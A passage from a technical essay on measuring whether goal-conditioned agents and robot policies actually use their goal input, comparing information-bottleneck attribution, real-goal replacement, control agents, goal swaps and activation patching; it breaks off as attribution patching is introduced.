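If the loss used the correct action as its target instead of the agent's own, the optimisation could make the agent look better than it is, as it did with ResNet-50 in the experiments by Schulz and colleagues. Suppose a robot always turns left at a fork where the correct turn is right. The optimisation would search for a pattern of noise in the embedding that makes the network turn right. If it found one, the test would wrongly indicate that the robot reads a number it ignores.

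For a similar reason, reward is a poor substitute for the action distribution. Shi and colleagues found that their masked driving agent got more reward than the original on nine of ten maps, presumably because the mask removed distractions. The higher reward shows that the masked agent was no longer behaving as the original did.

Step 5 has to average the noised probabilities before the comparison. A policy that always turns one way gives the other turn a probability of 0, and a single unlucky draw would then make the divergence infinite.

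The bottleneck should also be fitted to all the goals together. Suppose an agent's goal input is +1 for right and −1 for left, and the agent turns right when the input is above 0.8 and left otherwise. It obeys both goals perfectly. Given pure noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) instead, it turns left about 79% of the time and right only 21% of the time. A tester who tried only the left goal would conclude that the agent hardly needed its goal input.

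### The T-maze in numbers

The agent in the T-maze now turns right at the junction if the number it receives is positive and left if it is negative. The two goals, +1 and −1, are equally likely, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. When the goal is +1, the mixture has mean λ and standard deviation 1 − λ, so the agent still turns right with probability Φ(λ/(1 − λ)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both goals lie one standard deviation from the mean, so IBA's information penalty simplifies to −ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ) nats.

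| Share of signal, λ | Bits counted by IBA | Bits about the goal in the noised input | Bits about the goal in the turn | Obedient agent keeps its turn | Goal-blind agent keeps its turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 84% | 100% |
| 2/3 | 1.26 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 100% |

At 0 bits, the goal-blind agent still makes the same turn, but the obedient agent's turn becomes a coin flip and recovers as more signal gets through. The states have to include the junction because both agents would keep moving up in the corridor at 0 bits.

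The turn can carry at most 1 bit, but IBA's count passes 1 bit before λ reaches 2/3 and keeps rising without limit. Most of the excess comes from the mismatch between IBA's reference and the true average distribution, a term that *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) also derives for a bottleneck on an agent's goal. At λ = 2/3, the noised input has two humps, around +2/3 and −2/3, while IBA's reference has a single broad hump around 0. The information is 0.91 bits and the mismatch is 0.35 bits, so IBA counts 1.26 bits. The agent loses a little more information when it reduces the noised input to its sign.

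In that model, training adjusts the reference to shrink the mismatch. The mismatch is easier to fix when testing a goal input with a short list of goals, because the true average distribution is then the average of a few normal distributions, one per goal. Measuring the divergence from that average gives the third column of the table instead of the second.

The correction matters more for an embedding, where duplicated units inflate the count. Suppose the network copies the goal into 100 units, each with its own noise, and the next layer averages them. At λ = 0.1 the agent keeps its turn 87% of the time, and the IBA count is 2.2 bits. With the single number, the same behaviour would need only 0.72 bits. The goal carries 1 bit in both cases.

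The sweep over β is necessary because the number of bits passed depends on β. For the obedient agent, the best λ at β = 10 passes 0.002 bits and keeps the turn 51% of the time. At β = 1 it passes 0.26 bits and keeps 69%, at β = 0.1 it passes 1.38 bits and keeps 99%, and at β = 0.01 it passes 1.80 bits and keeps 99.9%. At β = 10, the number of bits passed is nearly the same as for a goal-blind agent, but the change in action is close to 1 bit for the obedient agent and exactly 0 for the goal-blind one.

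(When the goal is a single number, there is nothing to optimise, and a tester can try twenty values of λ in turn. The ten noise draws that Schulz and colleagues used at each step are enough to guide an optimisation but not to report a result. For a true rate of 84%, ten draws leave a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A thousand bring it down to about 1.)

### Gaussian noise or another real goal

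The noise in IBA produces goals that nobody would ever give the agent, such as 0.3 in the T-maze. The alternative is to draw a replacement from the list of real goals. If the draw follows the same probabilities p(g) and can return the original goal, averaging over the draws gives exactly the default policy, π₀(a|s). The change in action with no signal is then exactly the action-goal information in that state. For the obedient agent at the junction, this is 1 bit. (The draw has to be able to return the original. With two goals, a draw that never did would always give the agent the opposite goal, which hides nothing.)

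Gaussian noise gives the same answer only if the network treats noise as it would treat a random goal. This holds for the agent that turns by the sign, but not for the agent with its threshold at 0.8, whose change in action under pure noise averages 1.29 bits even though the turn can reveal only 1 bit. A worse case is an agent that turns left for both +1 and −1 but stops when the input is between −0.5 and 0.5, because such values never appeared in training. This agent ignores real goals, but pure noise lands in that range 38% of the time, so the test would wrongly suggest that the agent reads its goal.

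There is some evidence from language models that the choice matters in practice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the components that recall a fact or complete a sentence. They compared adding Gaussian noise to key words with swapping in similar real words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times higher than real words did. In a smaller model, noise made one component look harmful to the task, although earlier work had found it helpful. They suspect that noise disrupts the network by giving it inputs unlike any in training, and they recommend real words. Their noise was much stronger than IBA's, at three times the usual spread, so the problem is probably milder here.

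How much the replacement matters also depends on what is being measured. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only one group of components in a language model and replaced the rest. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they came from another input. The higher figure is misleading, because zeros also removed components that had been working against the prediction. By contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that its ranking of components in GPT-2 was stable under zeros, averages, resampled values and Gaussian noise with matched mean and spread. A simpler ranking, which removed one component at a time, scored 0.69 with resampled values and 0.70 with matched noise, but 0.60 with zeros. Matched noise may therefore be a fair substitute for real values in some networks. Zeros are a bad choice for a goal input in any case,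 because if the goal is a target position, zero is also a real position.

A tester can also vary the signal using only real goals, by keeping the original goal with probability q and otherwise drawing one from the list. The VBB passes its goal in much the same way, but its replacement is normally distributed noise. In the T-maze, q = 0.5 passes 0.19 bits and preserves 75% of the turns, q = 0.9 passes 0.71 bits and preserves 95%, and q = 1 passes exactly 1 bit and preserves 100%. The bit counts include no mismatch, because the replacement leaves the overall distribution of goals unchanged.

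The disadvantage of using real goals is that every draw keeps or discards the whole goal. Gaussian noise with a separate λ for each number could show that a robot reads the horizontal coordinate of its target but not the vertical one, or that it needs the position only to the nearest metre. A sensible approach is to use real goals to test whether the agent reads its goal at all, and Gaussian noise to find out which part it reads and how precisely. If the two methods give different answers to the first question, the result from real goals should take precedence.

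### Controls

A result near zero could mean that the agent ignores its goal or that the tester put the noise in the wrong place. The first control is therefore an agent known to follow its goal. The tester can train one with the same network design and goal coding, in scenes where every goal is equally common, and then confirm that it reaches whatever goal it is given. If the test doesn't detect that this agent reads its goal at its decision states, the test is broken. The control agent's curve also shows how much actions should change when an agent fully follows its goal, which is a more informative comparison for the audited agent than a theoretical maximum.

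The opposite control is an agent trained on shuffled goals. For an agent that learns by imitation, this means giving each recording a goal from another recording chosen at random, so that the goal carries no information about the action. Zhou and colleagues replaced up to 75% of the training goals with unrelated states; this control replaces all of them. The goals have to be reshuffled on every pass through the data, or a large network could memorise which false goal belongs to which recording. In reinforcement learning, the agent would be shown one goal and rewarded for reaching another. An agent trained in either way should score close to zero. Its score is the background level, and if an audited agent scores no higher, the test provides no evidence that it reads its goal.

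Randomising the agent's weights tests whether the goal reading depends on training. Schulz and colleagues used randomised weights to check that IBA's maps depended on what the network had learned. A random network's goal reading usually isn't zero, because its connections pass some of the goal through to the action. It may even respond to the goal more strongly than a trained goal-blind network, because training hasn't suppressed the response. If the audited agent's curves look the same after randomisation, in both the junction and the corridor, they reflect the network's design and not its learned policy. The tester has to measure the embedding's mean and spread again after each randomisation, since both may have changed.

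A further check for embeddings can be adapted from *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which compares the effect of an intervention on an image network with that of other disturbances of the same size in the same place. The equivalent here is to measure how far the embedding moves when one real goal replaces another, then move it equally far in random directions. If a random move changes the action as much as a new goal does, the network may be reacting to the disturbance and not to the goal.

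### Continuous actions

When an agent has a few discrete actions, its network outputs the probabilities that step 6 compares. A robot arm's movements are continuous, and some policies for them output a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ_a. For these policies, the divergence between two outputs is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ_a², in nats. Averaging this over the noise draws gives an upper bound on the change in action, so a result of zero still means no change. But the bound can be very loose. If two equally likely goals call for hand positions 10 cm apart and σ_a is 1 cm, replacing one goal with the other gives 50 nats, or about 72 bits, even though the action can carry at most 1 bit about which goal the arm has. To get that figure, the tester has to sample actions and compare them with the averaged distribution.

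For policies of this kind, the curve is also related to the Jacobian measure used by Zhou and colleagues. When λ is close to 1, the noise barely changes the goal, so the Jacobian largely determines the change in action. When λ is 0, noise replaces the goal completely, and the change in action approximates the action-goal information. The Jacobian alone would not detect that the agent that turns according to the sign of its goal is using that goal.

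Many VLAs generate a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, so two runs differ even when the goal is the same. The tester should therefore give the original and the noised run the same starting numbers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* similarly uses the same random replacements in both conditions it compares. Policies trained by flow matching, like those of Yu and colleagues, predict at each step the direction in which to move the numbers. Their loss compares this prediction with recorded human actions. In a test of whether the agent reads its goal, the target should instead be the frozen policy's prediction with the goal intact.

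Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison in four robot policies. They applied each policy's output stage to its intermediate layers and measured how far a changed instruction shifted the predicted action at the same layer and refinement step. For image input, *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) blurs random patches of π0.5's camera images on a 7×7 grid and sums the distances between the original and altered actions. These distances are not in bits, so the controls have to provide the scale, with the shift in the agent trained on shuffled goals treated as zero and the shift in the agent known to obey treated as large.

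### Written instructions

An instruction enters a VLA as a sequence of tokens, each with an embedding of perhaps thousands of numbers. The noise has to be added to these embeddings before the first transformer layer, because the transformer layers may mix information from words and image patches. When Jiang and colleagues applied IBA to BERT, some late layers gave useful scores, but BERT reads only text. In a VLA, the position that started as the word "soup" may contain information about the soup's location by the ninth layer. Their tests also show how wide the sweep over β has to be. When β was one millionth or less, the bottleneck had so little effect that the scores resembled those from the unaltered activations.

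LIBERO's Goal suite already contains decision states, since it uses the same scene for ten instructions. At the start of an episode, the action can carry at most 3.3 bits about the instruction, and probably carries less, because several tasks may begin with the same movement. For the version of the test with real goals, the tester draws a replacement from all ten instructions, including the original. In suites where the scene reveals the task, the tester has to write new requests for objects already in view.

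The replacement should be an instruction the robot could sensibly have received. Jiang and colleagues tried replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence, and replacing only the noun with one for an object outside the scene or for another visible object. On LIBERO, random sentences lowered success for all four policies, while changing only the noun generally had smaller effects that varied with the task. A random sentence removes the goal but is also unlike anything in training, so some of its larger effect may come from its unfamiliarity rather than the missing goal.

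Adding noise to the embeddings also doesn't hide the number of tokens. "Pick up the milk" is shorter than "pick up the tomato sauce", and a policy could use that difference even with λ at 0. The tester can choose instructions with equal numbers of tokens, or replace the whole instruction with another real one so that the length changes along with the words.

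## When the measurement gives the wrong answer

A bottleneck on the goal input can give a value close to zero for an agent that uses its goal, and well above zero for an agent that ignores it. Most of these errors have simple causes and are easy to fix. Tests of other attribution methods show how often such errors happen, though few involved agents and none involved a goal input.

### False zeros

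The most likely cause is that β is too high. The optimisation can set λ to 0, which passes no bits and leaves only the resulting change in action in the loss. The best λ can't have a higher loss than that, so the bits passed can't exceed the change in action at λ = 0 divided by β. Suppose the courier robot takes the correct turning at a two-way fork only 60% of the time. Its turn carries 0.029 bits about the goal. The bottleneck therefore passes at most 0.029 bits at β = 1, and at most 0.003 at β = 10, which looks like goal-blindness.

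The tester can fix this by measuring the change in action at λ = 0, which doesn't depend on β. If the tester computes that change from the full list of real goals, a goal-blind robot scores exactly 0, so even 0.029 bits is a clear positive.

A β that suits a single number may be too high for an embedding, and the version of IBA matters too. With β at 10/k, the per-sample bottleneck of Schulz and colleagues left ResNet-50 with nearly perfect accuracy, but their readout bottleneck reduced the network's accuracy from 76.0% to 66.0%.

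A tester can also fail to detect that an agent reads its goal by sampling the wrong states. If one step in fifty is at a fork, 20 randomly chosen steps have a 67% chance of including no fork, and 100 steps still have a 13% chance. The choice of goals can cause the same error. If rooms 12 and 16 are both to the left of the fork, an obedient robot turns left for either. Choosing the states and goals from a floor plan solves both problems, and the tester can confirm the choice by running the obedient control agent.

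The measurement can mislead when the scene also shows the goal. Suppose each parcel has a printed label with the room number. The label multiplies the odds of the correct turn by 150, and the typed number multiplies them by 20. If the tester varies the typed number and leaves the label alone, the turn carries only 0.06 bits about the typed number, because the label usually determines the turn. With the label covered, the turn carries 0.72 bits. The low reading is correct for labelled parcels, but it becomes a false zero if the tester concludes from it that the robot can't follow a typed number.

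IBA has trouble with duplicate evidence in images as well. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, generated pairs of image patches, each of which was enough by itself to produce a classifier's full score for a label. A fair method should credit both. They measured the correlation between the credit given to the two patches, and it was −0.223 for IBA, so more credit for one patch tended to mean less for the other. It was −0.680 for Extremal Perturbation, which also searches for a small region that preserves the output. (A high correlation is not always a good sign. Guided backpropagation scored 0.703, but it also credited patches that had no effect.)

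For the courier robot, the remedy is to run the test four times: with both copies of the number intact, with noise in the typed number, with the label covered, and with both copies removed. If the robot still makes the turn when either copy is removed, but not when both are, it can use either one.

Memory causes a similar error. Suppose the agent in the T-maze stores its goal at the first step and ignores the goal input afterwards. A tester who adds noise to that input only at the junction will see the same turn every time and record 0 bits, although the agent follows its goal perfectly. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) repeatedly altered a game while an agent played it, and they expected this method to work poorly on agents with memory.

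The tester should clear the memory, replace the goal from the first step, and feed the agent the recorded observations up to the junction. The replacement must stay the same throughout the episode, because an agent can average out noise that changes. With λ = 0.5 and new noise at every step, an agent that averages its five readings would still make the same turn 99% of the time, compared with 84% for an agent that gets one reading. Reporting the bits for a single step would then understate how much information about the goal reached the agent.

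### False positives

IBA's count can be positive only because the optimisation hasn't removed a signal the agent doesn't need. With λ at its usual starting value of 0.993, a single goal number in the T-maze counts as 7.2 bits, even if the agent is goal-blind. The optimisation should bring this down to zero, but it may stop early or use too small a β. At the smallest β that Schulz and colleagues report, the count rose during optimisation, from 2.5 to 3.17 nats per unit. Again, the change in action at λ = 0 shows whether the agent reads its goal, as long as the replacement is another real goal.

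Noise that resembles no real goal can change the actions of an agent that treats all real goals alike. A T-maze agent that turns left for both goals but stops when it sees unfamiliar values near zero would score 0.70 bits under pure Gaussian noise. An agent that obeys its goal 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, so the test would rank it below the agent that treats both goals alike.

Using real goals avoids this if they make sense in the scene. A robot told to "open the drawer" in a kitchen without drawers may do something odd, because it has never received that instruction in such a kitchen. The tester should leave out goals that the agent can't carry out from the current state, or at least report them separately.

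Sometimes the agent reads less of its goal than the tester assumes. Suppose the goals are rooms 212, 214, 312 and 314, and the robot reads only the first digit. At the lift it scores 1 bit, the same as a robot that reads the whole number. It then delivers every parcel to the correct floor but half of them to the wrong room. Testing at the fork upstairs with goals that differ in only one part, such as 212 and 214, exposes the problem.

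Or the robot may respond only to whether it has a goal. Suppose it waits when nobody has typed a number and drives to room 12 whatever number is typed. If the tester's list consists of 12, 14 and a blank, all equally likely, the robot scores 0.92 bits. Without the blank, it scores 0. Some robot policies react to an empty instruction, so a list meant to test whether the agent distinguishes between goals shouldn't include a blank.

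Estimating probabilities from sampled actions raises the score slightly by chance. An agent that picks at random from four actions, tested 20 times on each of ten goals, would score about 0.1 bits on average, because its action counts would differ by chance between goals. The tester can estimate this background level by shuffling the goals among the recorded actions and recomputing the score many times. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses shuffling tests of this kind to compare which parts of an image matter to different models. It notes that most attribution research on shortcuts examines images one at a time and has no statistical test across a dataset.

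### How IBA did in direct tests

Khakzar and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods credit irrelevant features. They put two patches on a background of noise. One raised the classifier's score for label A. The other raised its score for label B but had almost no effect on A, so it should have received no credit in an explanation of A's score. IBA averaged 0.211 on this test over 1,000 images, where 0 is ideal. That was better than integrated gradients (0.534) or the plain gradient (0.835), but worse than Grad-CAM (0.135) and Extremal Perturbation (0.047).

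IBA did worse in early layers, scoring 0.315 in the earliest layer tested and 0.211 in the latest (lower is better). This matters for a goal test, which has to add its noise early, before the network combines the goal with the state. But the problem should be smaller for a separate goal input, because some of the misplaced credit in an image probably comes from blurring between neighbouring regions, and a separate goal input has no neighbouring regions.

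A variant with a single patch is more worrying. The patch raised the score for label A and had almost no effect on the score for label B, yet IBA still tended to highlight the patch when the target was B. The team suspect that every method based on removing parts of the input highlights the only predictive feature available, even if it predicts something else. A goal test is similar because the goal is the only input behind the bottleneck. Using the agent's own action as the target should largely prevent the error, because a goal-blind agent takes the same action at λ = 0, so the optimisation gains nothing by letting information through.

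*AttributionLab* (2023) is more favourable to IBA. In a controlled setting, IBA had high precision and recall for features that supported the output, and did best of the three methods in its group. It could not identify features that counted against the output. This matters less for an agent if the tester covers all the goals, since a number that counts against turning left should change how often the robot turns left.

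### Attribution maps of game-playing agents

The evidence on agents concerns saliency maps, which are attribution maps of the pixels an agent sees. Atrey and colleagues looked at 90 papers and found that 11 of them used such maps to interpret an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

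They then tested three explanations themselves. Most saliency methods alter pixels, but the team altered the game itself, so the agent always saw a picture the game could produce. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known explanation of how agents play it is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the saliency map did light up around the tunnel. But when the team moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the screen, the bright area did not reliably follow, which suggests that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

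In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The team froze the score, counted it down, reset it occasionally, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's play got worse by differing amounts, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the two changes ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. So the map correctly showed that the score mattered, but its brightness didn't indicate how much. In a third experiment, saliency for enemies bore almost no relation to their distance from the player, although the maps had seemed to show one.

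Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their argument counts against inferring an agent's goal from a picture of where it "looks", as in the CoinRun maps. It applies much less to replacing the typed room number and recording what the robot does, because they recommend that kind of experiment.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods that make saliency maps by covering or distorting parts of the screen and measuring how the agent's output changes. For each of four games, they took 1,000 states, distorted the whole screen, and then uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, most salient first. If the map is accurate, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly.

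No method did well throughout, even after the team tried 4,918 combinations of settings. Results depended heavily on the type of distortion. In Pac-Man, a method that covers patches in black scored 3.08 when the test also used black, but 0.54 when the test used random pixels, below the 0.85 of a randomly generated map. With grey patches, the method scored 2.98 on the random-pixel test but only about as well as a random map on the black test. The choice between Gaussian noise and real goals poses the same difficulty. However, a goal input can be replaced with another goal, which is the obviously correct choice, while a missing pixel in a video game has no such replacement.

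The choice of output also mattered. These agents estimate how much reward to expect from each action, and that estimate mixes the value of the situation with the advantage of one action over the others. SARFA, a method designed to isolate what is specific to the chosen action, generally did best at finding pixels that affected the advantage when the test used black. Simple covering did better at finding pixels that affected the value of the situation. In the maps the team inspected, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, while every other method regularly did. Similarly, a tester who measured an agent's expected reward could find that the goal affects it, because some rooms are further away, even if the goal never affects which way the agent turns.

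Huber and colleagues also randomised the agents' weights layer by layer. One method, Noise Sensitivity, produced maps that barely changed when they randomised the output layer. Scoring only the action the agent chose, instead of all actions together, largely fixed this.

Research on agents hasn't moved far beyond these results. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use saliency maps of agents mainly as an exploratory tool, and only two earlier studies had analysed them quantitatively and systematically. *HackAtari* (2024) gives an example from the tennis game Pong. Importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent has understood the game, when it may have learned a shortcut.

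Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the underlying problem is the lack of a complex system with known workings against which to check an attribution map. They rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient-based methods can analyse, and it reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. So far they have tried gradients on it only in a qualitative study. The rebuilt console is a test bed for attribution methods, but it does not yet show how well they work on agents, because its workings differ from those of a neural network trained to play on it.

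### Planted shortcuts

Researchers who study image classifiers can plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether attribution finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for hand X-rays labelled by age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. Their shortcuts were a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray from a child before puberty, and counted a model as relying on it if adding it to other X-rays changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. A clean model had to score below 10% for every shortcut.

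If the person using the method didn't know about the shortcut and had only ordinary images, none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it. This result is in the paper's title, but it doesn't apply directly to a goal input, because the tester knows where the goal enters. The relevant result is for a known shortcut. In that test, the team compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and two random images score far below 0.1.

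| Task | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

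Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution can detect a visible shortcut if the user knows what to look for. Their results for models that rely on the tag support this. But the clean models' maps also highlighted the tag, and for dog breeds the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more for the clean model than for the model that relied on it. A user who knows to look for the tag could therefore still wrongly conclude that a clean model relies on it. The methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the shortcut was known.

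They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. Participants who didn't know about the possible shortcuts never clearly rejected a bad model. Among those who did know, only the group using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names in advance. The groups using SmoothGrad or a ranking of influential training images gave a median of 3, and a group with no explanations gave 4. TCAV was also less prone to false alarms in the team's own measurements. Naming a suspected shortcut and measuring the model's dependence on it directly seems to work better than inspecting an attribution map. A goal test takes the same direct approach, measuring how much the agent depends on a goal named in advance.

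In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute part of this, objecting that the similarity scale is hard to interpret. In their own simple test, completely random maps scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, and ideal maps scored 1.000. They instead train another network to tell from a map whether the model it explains relies on a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for the final test.

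With maps from integrated gradients, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. Guessing would give 50%. On the second set, it succeeded even when the images lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing unusual. The maps therefore contain information about shortcuts that isn't visible to people.

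This is good evidence that attribution maps are informative, but weaker evidence that an auditor could use them to find an unknown shortcut. The shortcut was "unknown" only in that nobody pointed to it in the image, and the network learned from 140 labelled models per shortcut. An auditor with a single robot has no such set of models. Still, the result supports comparing a robot's reading with those of control agents.

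### When the suspect is known in advance

A newer experiment makes the false alarms look worse. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third no photograph had it. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC (a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog.

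Five common attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether the networks had trained on the informative watermark, the balanced watermark or none. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, while the type of watermark used in training explained at most 3%. Importance was highest for networks trained without a watermark. For some methods, reversing the numerical code for light and dark made the watermark less important than average, so their scores depended largely on the size of the input numbers.

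Clark and colleagues knew exactly where the watermark was, so knowing the location is not enough. They didn't test IBA, but IBA's count has a similar weakness. Suppose the goal is a single number, with one value in 90% of episodes and another in 10%. The rare value lies three standard deviations from the mean, so at λ = 0.5 it counts as 2.08 bits, while the common one counts as 0.48. This difference depends only on how often each value occurs, and the agent might ignore both. This is one more reason to rely on the change in action.

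Internal features of language models pose a similar problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features with SHAP, which divides an output among its contributing inputs, then artificially strengthened each feature and measured the effect. The SHAP scores correlated only moderately with the size of the effect, at 0.26 to 0.28, and did not significantly predict its direction. The experiment used the intervention as the standard for judging the attribution scores. Replacing a goal and recording the action is itself an intervention, so much of this objection doesn't apply to the reading at λ = 0, but it does apply to the finer question of which digit or word the agent used.

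Other recent tests went better, and all of them varied how strongly the training data favoured the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of dog pictures and found that the share of attribution falling on the patch grew too. Its method differs from IBA in that it traces an output back to parts of the training images. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at rates from 0% to 100% and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the importance of real concepts. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.82 on two image datasets, while three versions of a rival method failed to track the change reliably on both.

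A goal test could use the same design. The tester would train five control agents, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their goals shuffled, and check that the score falls as the shuffling increases. If it doesn't, the score isn't measuring goal reading, even if it looks plausible for the audited agent. Training five controls is easy for a maze agent but hard for a large robot policy.

Another check needs no extra training. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with examples where a suspicious cue is present but the correct label disagrees with it. If the model predicts the cue's label more often there than in examples without the cue, the cue is tested further. For the courier robot, this means putting parcels for room 14 in blue boxes and in plain boxes, and comparing how many of each go to room 12. A low bit count together with many wrong deliveries from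 blue boxes would suggest that the agent uses colour to choose the room. If the bit count is low but the deliveries are correct, the more likely explanation is a printed label, a memory or a mistake in the test.

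## Swapping, erasing and tracing the goal as rival tests

A tester can avoid most of these errors with a much simpler experiment, swapping the goal. The tester puts the courier robot at the fork with the same parcel, types 14 instead of 12, and checks whether it turns the other way. This needs no noise, no β and no access to the network's weights, so a tester should have a good reason for the extra work of a more elaborate test.

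### Changing the goal in a fixed scene

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) ran a clear version of this experiment. Their agents receive the goal as a direction and a distance. Both refer to an internal space that the agent learns during training, not to the map, so the direction can reflect the route around a wall.

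Researchers tested three trained policies for a simulated vehicle that can drive forwards and turn but can't move sideways. In a U-shaped maze, each policy attempted 42 combinations of start and goal from four initial headings, making 504 cases across the three policies. The researchers then reversed the goal direction given to each policy and left the distance, the starting conditions and the network unchanged. Success fell from 45.8% to 0.2%, or about one case. A policy that ignored the direction would have succeeded as often as before.

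The team also tried the direction to a wrong goal, a direction at right angles to the correct one, and a row of zeros. All three reduced success substantially, but they are not equally informative. The policy would almost never see zeros in training, and a reversed direction need not point to any real place, because the learned space has 64 dimensions and the maze has two. The policy may have failed on both because they were unlike anything it had learned from. The direction to a wrong goal is the most natural replacement, although the test still paired it with the distance to the correct goal.

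In a second task, a robot pushed a puck to a target. Reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still touched the puck frequently but had mostly lost the ability to push it the right way.

A swap test also needs changes that should not affect the action. *One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, pairs decision sensitivity (the action changes when the task does) with decision invariance (the action stays the same when only the wording changes). Without the invariance requirement, a policy that reacted erratically to any new input would pass. Swaminathan and colleagues ran something close to an invariance test in a simpler maze by replacing the goal with the midpoint of the shortest route to it. The policy's action pointed in a similar direction to the one it took with the original goal, with an average cosine of 0.79 (1 means the same direction,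 and 0 means a right angle). When they used a point equally far away but off the route, the cosine was −0.07.

Written goals need more care, because changing a word can spoil the task. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) gives the example of replacing "red mug" with another red object, where the new description might fit two things in the scene or name something the robot can't grasp. The paper's benchmark therefore starts from goals that the scene supports and builds minimal pairs, which differ in one factor but share the same first camera image.

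A robot given a valid replacement may still fail because it can't do the new task. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) notes this about its own 34 single-change instructions for LIBERO's Goal suite. Fang and colleagues reduce the problem by recording which object the gripper touches, whether or not the robot finishes the task. For the courier robot, the tester should record whether it heads for the new room, the old room or neither. Heading for the old room suggests that the robot ignores the number or that something overrides the number. Heading for neither could mean that the robot misreads the number or that the change has disrupted the robot.

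### Erasing the goal

Deleting the goal or replacing it with nonsense can give quite different results from a smaller change to the instruction. In LIBERO's Object suite, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the original task in 98.2% of trials with the correct instruction, 96.6% with random nouns in place of the objects' names, and 64.9% with a random sentence. The result with random nouns suggests that π0.5 hardly reads the instruction, while the result with a random sentence suggests that it relies on the instruction a good deal.

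The swap resolves much of this. When the instruction named another visible object, π0.5 completed the new task in 11.5% of trials and the old one in 69.5%. With real robots in six scenes, π0.5 completed the task with the requested object in 5.8% of trials and with the original object in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

Erasing the goal can also hide the fact that an agent reads it. *InstructMove* (2026) placed π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes and changed only the instruction. π0.5 could find a different target when given a valid new description, but when the instruction had no valid target, it often grasped an object anyway. A tester who checked only whether the robot grasped something would conclude that the instruction didn't matter, even though it affected which object the robot chose.

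### Tracing the goal through the network

A swap shows that the goal affects the action, but not where in the network this happens. Activation patching can narrow down the location:

1. Run the network with the original goal and save its activations.
2. Run it in the same state with a different goal.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer and position, insert the activation saved from the first.
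4. Measure how far this moves the output back towards that of the first run.
5. Do the same for every other layer and position of interest.

If M is a score for the output, such as the probability of turning towards room 12, then

effect = M(second run with the saved activation) − M(second run)

A large effect shows that the activation carries information the network uses. But each layer and position needs a separate run, so testing 50 positions in each of 32 layers would take 1,600 runs for one state and one pair of goals.

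Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

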